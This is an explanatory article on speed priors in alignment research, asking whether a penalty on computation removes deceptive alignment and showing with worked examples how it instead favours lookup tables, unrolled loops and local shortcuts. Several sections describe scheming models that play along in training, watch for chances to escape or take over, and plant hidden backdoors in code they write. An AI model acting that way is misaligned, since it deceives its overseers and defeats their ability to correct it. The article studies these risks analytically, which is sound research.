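# Why fast programs may generalize badly, and whether speed pressure reaches what a learned search finds

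## Speed priors and the hope placed in them

A speed prior is a rule for choosing among computer programs, and it favours those that need less computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea around 2000 in work on the theory of prediction, as an alternative to the older preference for short programs. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, later took up the idea. They hoped that penalizing a model for computation would remove unwanted reasoning, in particular any planning to deceive the people who train it.

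### Choosing among programs that fit the data

Training a machine-learning system amounts to searching for a program that gives the right answers on a set of examples. Usually many programs do. Suppose the inputs are strings of four bits, and the training data label 0000 "no" and 0100, 0010 and 0111 "yes". A program that answers "yes" whenever the string contains a 1 gets all four right, and so does one that answers "yes" whenever the number of 1s is odd. The two programs disagree on the new input 0110, and nothing in the examples favours either.

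The prior, a weighting over candidate programs set before any data arrive, decides between programs that fit the data equally well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program p after seeing data D is proportional to P(D | p) × P(p). Programs that fit the data perfectly all have the same P(D | p), so their relative probabilities after training are the same as in the prior. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives the example of gravitation. A theory with separate laws for apples on distant planets matches every observation made so far, but physicists still expect those apples to fall because a single law is simpler.

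When researchers speak of the prior in neural network training, they mean whatever makes training settle on one well-fitting network over another, including any penalty the designers add. Training doesn't involve an actual list of programs with a weight assigned to each.

### Measures of cost

A program answers "yes" whenever a four-bit string contains a 1. It reads the string from left to right and stops at the first 1.

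| Measure | Definition | Value for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits needed to write the program down | 144 |
| Worst-case runtime | Steps on the slowest input | 4 |
| Average runtime | Mean number of steps over the inputs | 1.875 |
| Circuit size | Number of logic gates | 3 |
| Circuit depth | Gates on the longest path from input to output | 2 or 3 |

A simplicity prior favours programs with short descriptions. In its standard form, a program of *l* bits gets the weight 2^(−*l*), so each extra bit halves the weight. The description length here is that of the Python expression `lambda s: "1" in s`, which has 18 characters of eight bits each, or 144 bits. The length would be different in another programming language. Theorists often dismiss this difference on the grounds that changing the language only adds a constant, but Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), doubts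 that anyone knows when such constants are harmless.

We measure runtime as one step for each bit the program reads. Of the sixteen possible strings, eight begin with a 1 and take one step, four take two, two take three, and the remaining two (0001 and 0000) take four. The total is 30 steps, or an average of 1.875 per string.

A circuit does the same job with a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. It needs at least three OR gates, because two can take in only three of the four bits. Three gates in a chain have depth 3, but arranging them as a tree, with two gates working side by side and the third joining their results, reduces the depth to 2. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that reaches a given performance.

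Whether a speed prior penalizes average or worst-case runtime matters for deception. Under a worst-case penalty, the program above could idle for three steps on every string that begins with a 1 without increasing its penalty. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a survey of the subject, credits Paul Colognese with the general point that a worst-case penalty leaves room for unwanted reasoning on every input that takes less than the maximum runtime, while an average penalty applies to runtime on every input.

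### Why runtime alone is not a prior

The weights in a probability distribution must add up to one. If each program of length *l* gets weight 2^(−*l*), and no program is the beginning of another, the weights have a finite sum and can be rescaled to meet this requirement.

Runtime on a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that works on a tape one step at a time, cannot by itself define a probability distribution over programs. If a program halts after ten steps, one can append any number of instructions that it never reaches without changing its runtime, so infinitely many programs halt after ten steps. If weight depends on runtime alone, they all get the same weight. Any positive weight makes the total infinite, and a weight of zero excludes every ten-step program. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, concludes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that Turing-machine time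 needs to be combined with something like a simplicity term to yield a distribution.

Circuit size does not have this problem. With *n* input bits and *s* gates, each gate computes one of 16 possible functions and takes each of its two inputs from at most *n* + *s* sources, so there are at most (16(*n* + *s*)²)^*s* circuits of that size if the last gate gives the output. Because this number is finite, the circuits of each size can share a total weight of 2^(−*s*), which keeps the sum over all sizes finite. Writing down such a circuit takes roughly *s*(4 + 2 log₂(*n* + *s*)) bits, the base-2 logarithm of the same bound. Gate count is therefore a sort of description length, and Hubinger accordingly says that circuit size has a simplicity prior hidden inside it.

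### Where the term comes from

Schmidhuber wanted a computable prior, unlike the classic simplicity prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he suggested weighting possible histories of the universe in inverse proportion to the resources needed to compute them, and he later used the prior's name as the title of a conference paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002). His formula penalizes long programs as well as slow ones. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains that the prior is named for speed because, in the limit of long sequences, only the fastest explanations of the data contribute to the prediction.

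Alignment writers use the term more loosely. Hubinger says he uses "the speed prior" to mean a class of priors, including those that combine circuit size with circuit depth and those that combine Turing-machine time with description length. In this wide sense, a speed prior is any prior that favours programs using less computation. A pure speed prior penalises only computation, while a mixed one also penalises description length.

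### Why deception should cost computation

Interest in speed grew out of a worry about simplicity. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that some very short programs are powerful planners with very simple goals, and that the shortest program for a hard enough task is likely to be one of them. Most simple goals are not the intended one. Many planners with other goals would still benefit from being selected in training, perhaps because they could pursue those goals afterwards, so they would perform well until training ended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this deceptive alignment. A deceptive model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later.

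A deceptive model has more to work out than an honest one. An honest model that has the task as its goal can start on the task immediately. A deceptive model must first recognise that it is in training, infer that the process will alter or discard models that do badly, and conclude that complying now will help it pursue its own goal later. It must then do the same work on the task as the honest model. It must also keep checking whether training has ended, since otherwise it would never act on its own goal. None of this extra work improves its answers on the training data, so a penalty on computation should favour the honest model.

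The 2022 survey compares an employee who just wants to do the job with one who also thinks about how the work will look to the boss and whether a good impression might eventually lead to the boss's job. The second employee has more to think about. The survey turns this intuition into a conjecture that if a set of tasks does not require deception, then a program that solves them to a given standard and is minimal in average runtime, maximum runtime, circuit size or circuit depth is not deceptive. It does not prove the conjecture, and it warns that most arguments in this area rest on high-level reasoning.

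Even if the conjecture holds, it does not imply that the model will be aligned. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the same consideration to explain why training might produce a model that cares about the reward signal itself, which is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a penalty on time might make planners less likely to arise, but that if one does arise and the intended goal is slow to model in full, the penalty favours a planner that pursues a stand-in that is faster to model.

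### Christiano's question

In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Paul Christiano (2018) used "daemon" to mean a goal-directed reasoner that arises inside a predictor and predicts well only while that suits its goals. He was fairly convinced that daemons afflict Solomonoff's method of prediction, and he blamed "too much compute", because the method doesn't limit how long a program may run. He suspected that selecting for computational efficiency alone would eliminate them, so he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon.

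His intuition was that it cannot. If a circuit uses gates to compute whether it should predict well, and the answer is always "yes", one could delete those gates and hard-code the answer. The resulting circuit would be smaller and would always try to predict well. In his other version of the argument, the daemon must contain a smaller circuit that does the real predictive work, and that smaller circuit would have been selected instead.

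This is hard to prove. The natural strategy is to describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit with equal performance. But the scheming and the useful work might be so entangled, in the extreme case by cryptographic obfuscation, that no efficient procedure can separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show that it does without an efficient way to find it. Christiano also admitted that "daemon" had no exact definition.

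He did not think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity prior. Neural networks, for instance, often use the same weights in many places, which shortens their description but doesn't reduce computation. He valued the question as a clean case for developing concepts. Hubinger replied in 2019 that minimal circuits can be deceptive if the way to solve a task with the least computation is to learn the solution at run time.

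### How large the cost might be

Real training also rewards simplicity, so in practice the computation that deception uses must be weighed against whatever it saves in description length. Carlsmith, who calls deceptive models schemers, describes three kinds of "speed costs." A schemer has to use computation to decide to play along with training, to check whether the moment has come to escape or take over, and, if it also does damage in the meantime, such as planting backdoors in the code it writes, to carry out that sabotage and hide it.

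People who worry most about scheming tend to think all of this is easy for a capable model. Carlsmith largely agrees about the decision to play along, which may take only a moment's thought. He is more doubtful about how easily a model can keep checking for chances to escape. A closely monitored model that is repeatedly offered fake chances is like someone planning a crime in a police state that sets traps for criminals. Too much thought about escape takes capacity away from the task, and training penalizes that. He considers sabotage under supervision harder still.

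Carlsmith then compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters saved by a schemer's simpler goal. Suppose a network performs at most 10,000 serial steps per input, and a schemer spends at least ten of them deciding to play along instead of working on the task. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, so a goal that omits the concept would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The saving is probably much smaller, since a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway to fake it. For the two effects to balance, training would have to favor saving a given fraction of the parameters a thousand times as strongly as saving the same fraction of the computation, and he sees no reason to expect this.

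The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the model reasons its way to compliance afresh on every input. In a 2022 essay, Hubinger objects that a model with memory can store the conclusion, so that the speed penalty falls only on looking it up. Carlsmith partly accepts this, but replies that storing the conclusion takes up space, which makes the model less simple, and that checking for a chance to escape is harder to do once and for all. He also concedes that a network might do its scheming in parallel with useful work. His best guess is still that scheming's speed disadvantage outweighs its simplicity advantage, but he adds that both are small enough to be lost among accidents of training, such as when the developers happen to stop.

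Experiments on current language models complicate the premise that deception takes extra computation. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in which honesty required increasing sacrifices. It found that models tended to become more honest when they reasoned before giving a recommendation, especially when they reasoned for longer. Dishonesty in these tests meant a bad recommendation in a made-up situation, with no training process to deceive, so the result does not address the long-range planning that Carlsmith and Hubinger have in mind. It does suggest that a dishonest answer can take less computation than an honest one, in which case penalizing written-out reasoning would favor dishonesty.

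Two further objections apply even if deception always requires extra computation. The fastest program that fits the training data may be a lookup table or a shortcut that fails on new inputs. A fast program may also contain a search that returns slow programs, in which case the speed penalty doesn't apply to the program that ends up in control.

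## Why the fastest program may be a lookup table

A lookup table stores answers and retrieves them instead of computing them. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger claims that a strong enough penalty on computation, such as one on circuit depth or on a Turing machine's running time, selects a table that memorizes everything. A table of the training data would fit those data perfectly but hold no answer for any other input. Whether it would also use the least computation depends on how one measures computation.

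### Learning parity from 1,000 strings

The parity function outputs "yes" when a string contains an odd number of 1s. We can apply it to strings of 20 bits, of which there are 2^20 = 1,048,576. Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 of these strings, picked at random, with about half labeled "yes".

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Since each gate merges two values into one, 19 XOR gates reduce 20 bits to a single answer. In a tree, the number of values falls from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the depth is 5.

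A computer with random-access memory can treat the string as an address and fetch the value stored there. The table then takes one step, if a memory read counts as one. The rule takes eleven steps with ordinary instructions: five shifts and five XORs to fold the string onto itself, and one more instruction to isolate the last bit. On a processor that can count the 1s in a word with a single instruction, the rule takes two steps, which is still slower than the table.

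The training data fix the contents of only 1,000 memory cells. Each of the other 1,047,576 can hold either answer, so 2^1,047,576 different tables fit the data and answer in one step. One of them is the correct table for parity. A pure penalty on runtime gives all of them the same weight, and exactly half of them answer "yes" for any new string, so the prior gives no basis for predicting the answer.

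A Turing machine gives a different result because it has to move along its tape one cell at a time. The parity rule needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and takes 20 steps to read the string. A complete table needs a separate state for every possible beginning of a string, and it is no faster because it also has to read all 20 bits before it can answer.

A table of the training strings alone can stop sooner. It reads from left to right and answers as soon as all the training strings that start with the bits read so far have the same label. With 1,000 random training strings, it reads about ten bits on average, half as many as the rule. The saving on the worst training string is much smaller, since at least one pair of training strings with different labels probably shares its first 17 bits or so. On new strings the table is right only about half the time, because half of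 all strings with a given ten-bit beginning have an odd number of 1s.

### Circuits and adaptive computation

Both of these machines can do different work on different inputs. Christiano calls this adaptive computation. In a comment on *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), a post by Marc Carauleanu, he pointed out that circuits lack it. A program with random access can store a big table and use only a small part of it on each input. A circuit has the same gates for every input, so its size includes the entire table, even though each input needs only one entry.

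The simplest way to build a table as a circuit is to give each "yes" string its own group of 19 gates, which outputs 1 only on that string, and to join the groups with OR gates. For 500 "yes" strings this takes 9,999 gates. The depth is only 14 levels because the groups run in parallel, with five levels to recognise a string and nine to join the 500 results.

| Measure | Parity rule | Table of the 1,000 training strings | Table of all 1,048,576 strings |
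|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, if a memory read is one step | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Average steps on a Turing machine | 20 | about 10 | 20 |
| Circuit size | 19 | about 10,000 | about 10.5 million |
| Circuit depth | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Description length in bits | 208 | 21,000 | 1,048,576 |

The rule's description length is that of the Python expression `lambda s: s.count("1") % 2`, which has 26 characters, or 208 bits at 8 bits per character. The smaller table takes 21 bits per entry, 20 for the string and one for its label. A better encoding could come close to one bit per label, but 1,000 bits is still almost five times the length of the rule.

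A more efficient circuit could also share gates between the groups, so the table's 10,000 gates are not a minimum. Still, it is unlikely that any circuit smaller than the rule fits the data. A circuit with 18 gates can use at most 19 of the 20 bits. Flipping a bit it doesn't use changes the parity but not the output, so the circuit is wrong on exactly half of all strings. Its chance of fitting 1,000 random training strings is 2^(−1,000). There are at most about 2^261 circuits with 20 inputs and 18 gates, by the same bound that lets circuit size serve as a prior on its own, so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^(−738).

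The remaining candidates are other circuits with 19 gates. To take in all 20 bits, such a circuit must use every input and every intermediate result exactly once. If it computes anything other than parity or its opposite, at least one gate must be of the AND or OR type, which makes the circuit wrong on at least a quarter of all strings. By the same kind of count, it is extremely unlikely that any such circuit fits the training data. A penalty on circuit size therefore selects a circuit that is right on all 1,048,576 strings, after training on fewer than one in a thousand of them.

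*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) proves a general result of this sort. Its predictor goes through the inputs in a fixed order. It predicts each answer using the smallest circuit that agrees with all the answers so far, then sees the correct answer. After a wrong prediction, the smallest circuit that fits must have at least one more gate than before. The fitted circuit can never have more gates than the smallest circuit for the true function, so the predictor can't make more errors than the true function's smallest circuit has gates.

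Wyeth and Sturtivant build their circuits from NAND gates. An XOR takes four of these, and parity on 20 bits takes 19 XORs, so it needs at most 76 gates. The predictor would therefore make at most 76 errors over all 1,048,576 strings. This limit excludes ties, where two equally small circuits disagree about the next answer. They bound the number of ties separately and much more loosely. The result also applies only to inputs of a fixed length.

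A penalty on depth also favours the parity rule, though less decisively. A circuit of depth 4 can read at most 16 bits, so it almost certainly fails on the training data. A circuit of depth 5 has room for 32 inputs, and it can use the spare ones to compute parity correctly except when eight particular bits are all 1, which makes it wrong on one string in 256. Each such circuit has about a 2% chance of fitting 1,000 random strings. There are 125,970 ways to choose the eight bits, so we should expect about 2,500 of these circuits to fit, and a penalty on depth alone can't rule them out because they have the same depth as the correct rule.

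### When the computation is deep

Parity is unusually favourable to the rule because its steps can run in parallel. When a function's steps depend on one another, a depth penalty favours the lookup table instead.

Split a 20-bit string into two halves of ten bits. Flip each bit on the left if two particular bits on the right are both 1, then swap the halves. This takes ten AND gates and ten XOR gates on two levels. Now repeat the step 1,000 times and return the first bit of the result. Written out as a circuit, the computation has about 20,000 gates and a depth of about 2,000, assuming that no shortcut exists. (If the step used only XOR gates there would be one, since any number of repetitions would reduce to the parity of some fixed set of input bits.)

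The depth of a lookup table does not depend on how hard the stored answers were to compute, so a table of this function is no deeper than a table of parity. It is 24 levels deep if it stores all 1,048,576 strings and 14 if it stores only the 1,000 training strings. A strong penalty on depth therefore selects a table, and favors the smaller one because it is shallower.

*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022), which uses circuit depth as its speed prior, also concludes that this prior produces circuits that look up results in tables of the instances seen in training when computing them would take a deep circuit. If computing a result would add to the circuit's depth and the result never varies in training, the circuit will store it as a constant. But a depth penalty has no effect on calculations off the circuit's longest path. For example, a circuit of depth 10 can contain a calculation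 of depth 9 off that path that always gives the same result, because removing it would not reduce the circuit's depth.

With only 1,000 training strings, even a penalty on circuit size favours the table, which needs about 10,000 gates to the computation's 20,000 or so. But the table grows with the training data while the computation stays the same size, so the two are about equal at 2,000 strings, and beyond that the computation is smaller than a plain table. Sharing gates within the table would move this point but would not stop the growth. The loop is also very short to describe, which illustrates Wyeth and Sturtivant's remark that a short program can become a very large circuit if it runs for a long time.

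A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected to Hubinger's claim about depth, pointing out that some functions are shallower than their lookup tables. A table with *n* entries has a depth of order log *n*, whereas a function that just returns the last bit of its input has constant depth. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function to be deeper than order log *n*, which he considered a very mild assumption for any realistic task.

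How mild Hubinger's assumption is depends on which table *n* refers to. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels of eight bits each has 8 million bits. A table of every possible photograph would be about 8 million levels deep, far deeper than an image classifier. But to fit the training data, a table only has to contain the training photographs. With a million of them, half labelled "yes", the table needs 23 levels to recognise a photograph and 19 to join the results, or 42 in all. In a neural network, a unit that adds up a thousand inputs needs at least ten levels of gates, so five layers of such units are deeper than the table. If *n* refers to this smaller table, Hubinger's assumption is mild, and a pure depth penalty would lead to memorization on most tasks of interest.

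### What a lookup costs

The argument for tables on a random-access machine depends on counting a memory read as a single step. When Carauleanu asked whether a table would be faster than a model that learns at run time, he assumed that lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. In the comments, Leogao objected that a hash table, which uses a formula to turn each key into an address, takes constant time. Carauleanu replied that a fixed-length hash eventually gives different keys the same address, and that avoiding this makes lookup time logarithmic in the limit.

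Christiano agreed with Leogao that a table is always faster than learning at run time if a program has arbitrary adaptive computation. But he did not accept that a lookup takes constant time. Any reasonable low-level machine needs at least *n* + *m* operations to read *n* bits of input and write *m* bits of output. For parity on 20 bits, the minimum is 21 operations. The parity rule needs 40 (20 reads, 19 XORs and one write). The table is still faster by this count, but by a factor of about two instead of eleven.

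Christiano also mentioned measures that put even more weight on speed than circuit size does, such as query complexity, which counts how many bits of the input a program reads. Parity has the highest possible query complexity, since changing any bit changes the answer, while a lookup table of the training strings that stops early reads about half the bits. He concluded that anyone who wants to say exactly which program is fastest has to be much more careful about the model of computation.

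The commenter who had objected to Hubinger's claim about depth also proposed deriving the lookup time from physics. A signal can reach a volume proportional to *t*³ in time *t*, so fetching one of *n* entries takes time of order *n*^(1/3). If the machine must also shed heat through its surface, the number of gates within reach grows only as *t*², and the lookup takes time of order *n*^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, a lookup in a table with an entry for every 20-bit string takes about 100 time units in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

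The resulting "realizable-speed" prior favours the algorithm that answers fastest under a chosen model of physics. In the commenter's simple version, circuits occupy three-dimensional space without overlapping, each gate takes a fixed amount of time and space, and each wire takes time and space in proportion to its length. Hubinger asked how this differs from a penalty on circuit size. The commenter replied that gate count ignores the crowding of wires and favours a much deeper circuit if it saves a single gate. A penalty on wire length would usually favour the shallower circuit. The commenter also expected it to be better at breaking problems into parts, but called this an untested intuition.

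Counting wire length toward running time does make giant tables slow. If the function that repeats a step 1,000 times takes strings of 40 bits instead of 20, the computation is still about 2,000 levels deep and most of its wires can be short, but the complete table now has 2^40 entries, so a lookup takes time of order 10,000. A table of 1,000 training strings holds only about 41,000 bits, and the cube root of that is about 34, so a lookup is still fast. The proposal therefore does little against small tables, which are the ones that fit the training data without covering anything else.

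### When the claim holds

If storage isn't counted, Hubinger's claim is true of runtime on a random-access machine whenever the intended rule takes more steps than a lookup. On a Turing machine, it holds if the rule has to read more of the input than is needed to tell the training examples apart, or if it does much work after reading the input. One exception, raised in the comment thread under *Musings on the Speed Prior*, is that a Turing machine with a million states has to work out which state comes next. If that work counts toward runtime, a large table adds to runtime too.

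A table of *m* "yes" strings of *b* bits each has a depth of about log₂ *b* + log₂ *m*, so a depth penalty favours the table if the intended rule is deeper than that. A plain table needs roughly *b* × *m* gates, so a penalty on circuit size favours it only while the training set is small compared with the rule's circuit. If the prior also penalizes description length, the outcome depends on how the prior weighs bits against steps.

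A lookup table does harm only if the training data leave out inputs that matter later. Chess programs, for example, use databases that give the correct result for every position in certain endgames. In a comment on Carauleanu's post, the writer Gwern contrasts these databases, which take up a few petabytes, with the programs that can compute them, which take up kilobytes. The databases are fast, and they never have to generalize because they cover every position in those endgames.

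## Unrolled loops and local shortcuts

A program that computes its answers instead of looking them up can still fail outside its training data. Besides lookup tables, *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes two kinds of program that can fail this way. One replaces a loop with a fixed number of written-out steps, which Hubinger calls loop inlining and programmers also call loop unrolling. The other checks only the things that mattered in training.

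### Ten copies of a step

Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and pairs of them exchange balls according to a list of swaps. The task is to work out who ends up with which ball. The natural program is a loop that carries out one swap after another until the list ends. Suppose a swap takes three steps, and each pass through the loop takes two more, one to move along the list and one to test whether it has ended. A list of ten swaps then takes 50 steps.

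If no training list has more than ten swaps, a programmer can replace the loop with ten copies of the swap instructions. For a list of six swaps, the program jumps to the fifth copy and runs to the end. Including one step for the jump, six swaps take 19 steps instead of the loop's 30, and ten swaps take 31 instead of 50. A penalty on runtime therefore favours the unrolled program.

On a list of eleven swaps, the program runs all ten copies and leaves out the first swap, so the result is always wrong. On a list of twelve, it leaves out two swaps, and the result is right only if both exchange the same pair and so undo each other. There are ten possible pairs, so with random swaps this happens one time in ten.

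A circuit cannot loop, so every circuit for this task is unrolled. An eleventh copy of the swap would add gates without improving any answer on the training data, so a penalty on circuit size removes it. A penalty on description length favors the loop instead, because the loop contains the swap instructions only once.

### Spheres in a box

In Hubinger's example of a local shortcut, a program has to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing around in a fixed cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours.

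With 1,000 spheres, checking every pair for a collision takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 tests at each time step. If every sphere has twelve neighbours and the program checks only those, it needs 1,000 × 12 / 2 = 6,000 tests, about 83 times fewer. The predictions are the same as long as the spheres keep the same neighbours.

The 6,000 pairs on this fixed list are 1.2% of all pairs. Once the spheres have mixed thoroughly, any two are equally likely to meet, so the program catches about one collision in 83. In the other cases the spheres pass through each other. Well before then, when a sphere has exchanged three of its twelve neighbours for new ones, the program already misses about a quarter of that sphere's collisions. Each miss also sends two spheres in the wrong direction, which spoils later predictions even for pairs on the list.

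Hubinger expects a simplicity prior to favor the general rule instead, because handling only local collisions takes a longer program. Writing out the list in full takes 120,000 bits, at ten bits for each sphere's number, while checking all pairs takes a short nested loop.

### A fast program that is also general

The example compares a slow general program with a fast narrow one, but some programs are both fast and general. One such program divides the cube into 10 × 10 × 10 cells, each at least as wide as a sphere. Two spheres can touch only if their centres lie in the same cell or in adjacent ones, so at each time step the program sorts the 1,000 spheres into cells and tests only those pairs. If the spheres are spread at random, this takes about 11,000 tests, or 12,000 operations including the sorting.

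Molecular simulators often also use the grid to list all pairs of spheres that are close together, with a safety margin. They reuse the list for several time steps and rebuild it before the spheres have moved far enough to make it unreliable. If such a list also has 6,000 pairs and each rebuild takes 12,000 operations, rebuilding it every 20 time steps adds an average of 12,000 / 20 = 600 operations per time step.

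| Program | Operations per time step | After thorough mixing |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 499,500 | Correct |
| Grid, sorted at every step | about 12,000 | Correct |
| List of close pairs, rebuilt every 20 steps | about 6,600 | Correct |
| Fixed list of neighbours | 6,000 | Misses about 99% of collisions |

Replacing the all-pairs program with the fixed list saves 493,500 operations per time step. The rebuilt list achieves 99.9% of that saving by skipping pairs that cannot touch, without losing correctness or generality. A speed penalty also removes the last 600 operations, which makes the program less general because they guard against something that never happened in training.

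A small saving can still decide which program wins. A prior that halves a program's weight for each operation favours the fixed list by a factor of 2^600 over a single time step. The rebuilt list wins only if the prior also includes something that favours it, such as a penalty for the fixed list's 120,000 bits. The example therefore shows that a pure speed prior favours the less general program even when the general one is only slightly slower, but not that fast programs have to be narrow.

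A general method takes more computation in a circuit, because the wiring cannot change when the spheres move. The usual sorting circuit for 1,024 items makes 24,063 comparisons, four times as many as the fixed list needs in total, and it would still have to test for collisions afterwards.

### What varied training data can do

Hubinger replies to his own example that a prior on circuit size should still handle collisions at new positions within a region, because the program works with the spheres' coordinates rather than memorizing particular collisions. If the training data are diverse enough to include substantial mixing, he argues, the prior should learn the whole problem. He adds that nobody can implement an ideal simplicity prior and stay competitive, so the fair comparison is with priors that people can use.

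When programs can adapt their work to the input, a small increase in the number of colliding pairs is enough for the speed penalty to favour the general program. A fixed list must include every pair that collides anywhere in the training data. Once more than 6,600 different pairs have collided, only 600 above the original 6,000, the fixed list takes longer than the list that the general program rebuilds every 20 steps.

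Varied training data doesn't help in the same way against an unrolled loop. If the training lists need up to 100 swaps, a program with 100 copies of the swap is faster than the loop on all of them, but it fails on a list that needs 101. More varied data raises that limit, but the unrolled program remains faster than the loop. Relying on variety also requires developers to anticipate and produce the variation that will matter later.

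### Shallow shortcuts in transformers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how such a network can carry out a computation with many more steps than the network has layers. They studied machines with a finite number of states, where each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another. Parity is a machine of this kind with two states, and the five balls form one with 120.

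One solution is for the network to combine steps in pairs. For the balls, it can combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then pair up the results until one result remains. A hundred swaps take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with about log₂ *T* layers can do this for any finite-state machine and any sequence of *T* symbols. Many machines need only a constant number of layers, however long the sequence is. Parity needs one layer, which counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd. For the five balls, a constant number of layers is not enough for a network of reasonable width, unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

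To see whether training finds such shortcuts, they trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. There are more than 10^30 possible sequences, so a network could not succeed by memorizing them. On every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. Networks needed two layers to reach 99.8% on parity. On permutations of five objects, they needed 13 layers to reach 99.3% and got only 51.8% with eight. Typical runs did worse, and the median for two-layer networks on parity was 83%.

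The experiment capped depth but did not penalize computation, so it shows which solutions training finds when depth is limited. Liu and colleagues trained networks on parity using 40-bit strings in which 0s and 1s were equally likely, then tested them on strings with the share of 1s varied from 5% to 95%. The solutions were fragile, with accuracy falling as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, made no errors.

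Their explanation is that the transformer counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd only among those that appeared in training. When 90% of the bits are 1s, an average string contains 36 of them, and only about one in 11 million training strings has that many. Accuracy was also lower on strings whose counts were rare in training, which supports this explanation. Accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than the training length of 40, too. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, so that they included high position numbers, only partly reduced this drop.

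Two changes together restored accuracy. The network wrote down the state after each symbol and read it back before the next, a method known as a scratchpad, and a bias in its attention favoured recent symbols. With both changes, it did as well as the LSTM on unusual strings and on longer ones. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, since the network could keep taking the shortcut without using what it had written. This fix loses all the speed gained from the shortcut, because the network now needs a separate pass for every symbol.

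As with the spheres, a solution can in principle be both fast and general. The construction that combines steps in pairs gives the exact answer for every string of the length it is built for, whatever the share of 1s. Training produced a different shallow solution that depended on which counts were common.

### Putting the loop back

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer resembles an unrolled loop in which each iteration has its own weights, so it may have to learn the same step several times.

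Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) show in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* how unrolling a loop can hurt generalization. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a network must retrieve the performer first and then the spouse. If it has stored the second fact only in its early layers, it cannot use that fact in the later ones. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-step question during training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine the facts in that 5%, but a four-layer transformer looped twice, which does the same amount of computation, did.

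After training on chains of up to 12 steps, a network trained with eight loops could answer questions of up to 19 steps, and one trained with six loops reached 14. Both needed extra loops at test time to go beyond 12 steps. Extra loops helped only networks trained with more than four.

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the task with five balls. They trained on 2 to 10 swaps, gave the looped networks one pass per swap, and counted an answer as correct only if all five balls were in the right place. A single looped layer and an ordinary network of seven layers both scored 100% on new lists of the training length, but their scores differed on longer lists.

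| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, looped | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve wider separate layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The seven-layer network had presumably learned to combine several swaps per layer, a method that carried over only partly to longer lists. If it had ignored every swap after the tenth, it would have been right about 2% of the time on lists of 11 to 19 random swaps.

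Jung and colleagues chose seven layers because that came closest to the looped layer's average computation on the training lists. A penalty on average runtime would therefore barely distinguish between the two networks. A penalty on worst-case runtime would favour the seven-layer network, since the looped one makes ten passes on the longest training lists. A penalty on description length would favour the looped network, which generalized better, because it stores the weights of one layer instead of seven.

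Looping alone was not enough. In the results above, each swap was a single symbol and the network received no explicit position labels. With standard position labels, the single looped layer's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was also written as several words, accuracy fell to 0.3%.

*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) attributes the advantage of looping to how training proceeds. Longer sequences contain more complex patterns, and the simple patterns that were common in training become rare. The paper argues that looped attention is easier to optimize towards solutions that can handle the complex patterns.

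### When more loops do harm

Even the best looped networks of Jung and colleagues were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps. Running a network for longer can also spoil a correct answer, which is called overthinking. In the experiments of Kohli and colleagues, the network's confidence in the right answer rose with each loop to a peak and then declined steadily. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but did not stop it.

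*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit for a simplified transformer that decides which points of a graph are connected by a path. Each loop triples how far information about connections has spread. After training with three loops on paths of four points, the network classified every pair correctly on paths of 16 points when it ran for six loops. It missed connections with fewer loops and reported false ones with more.

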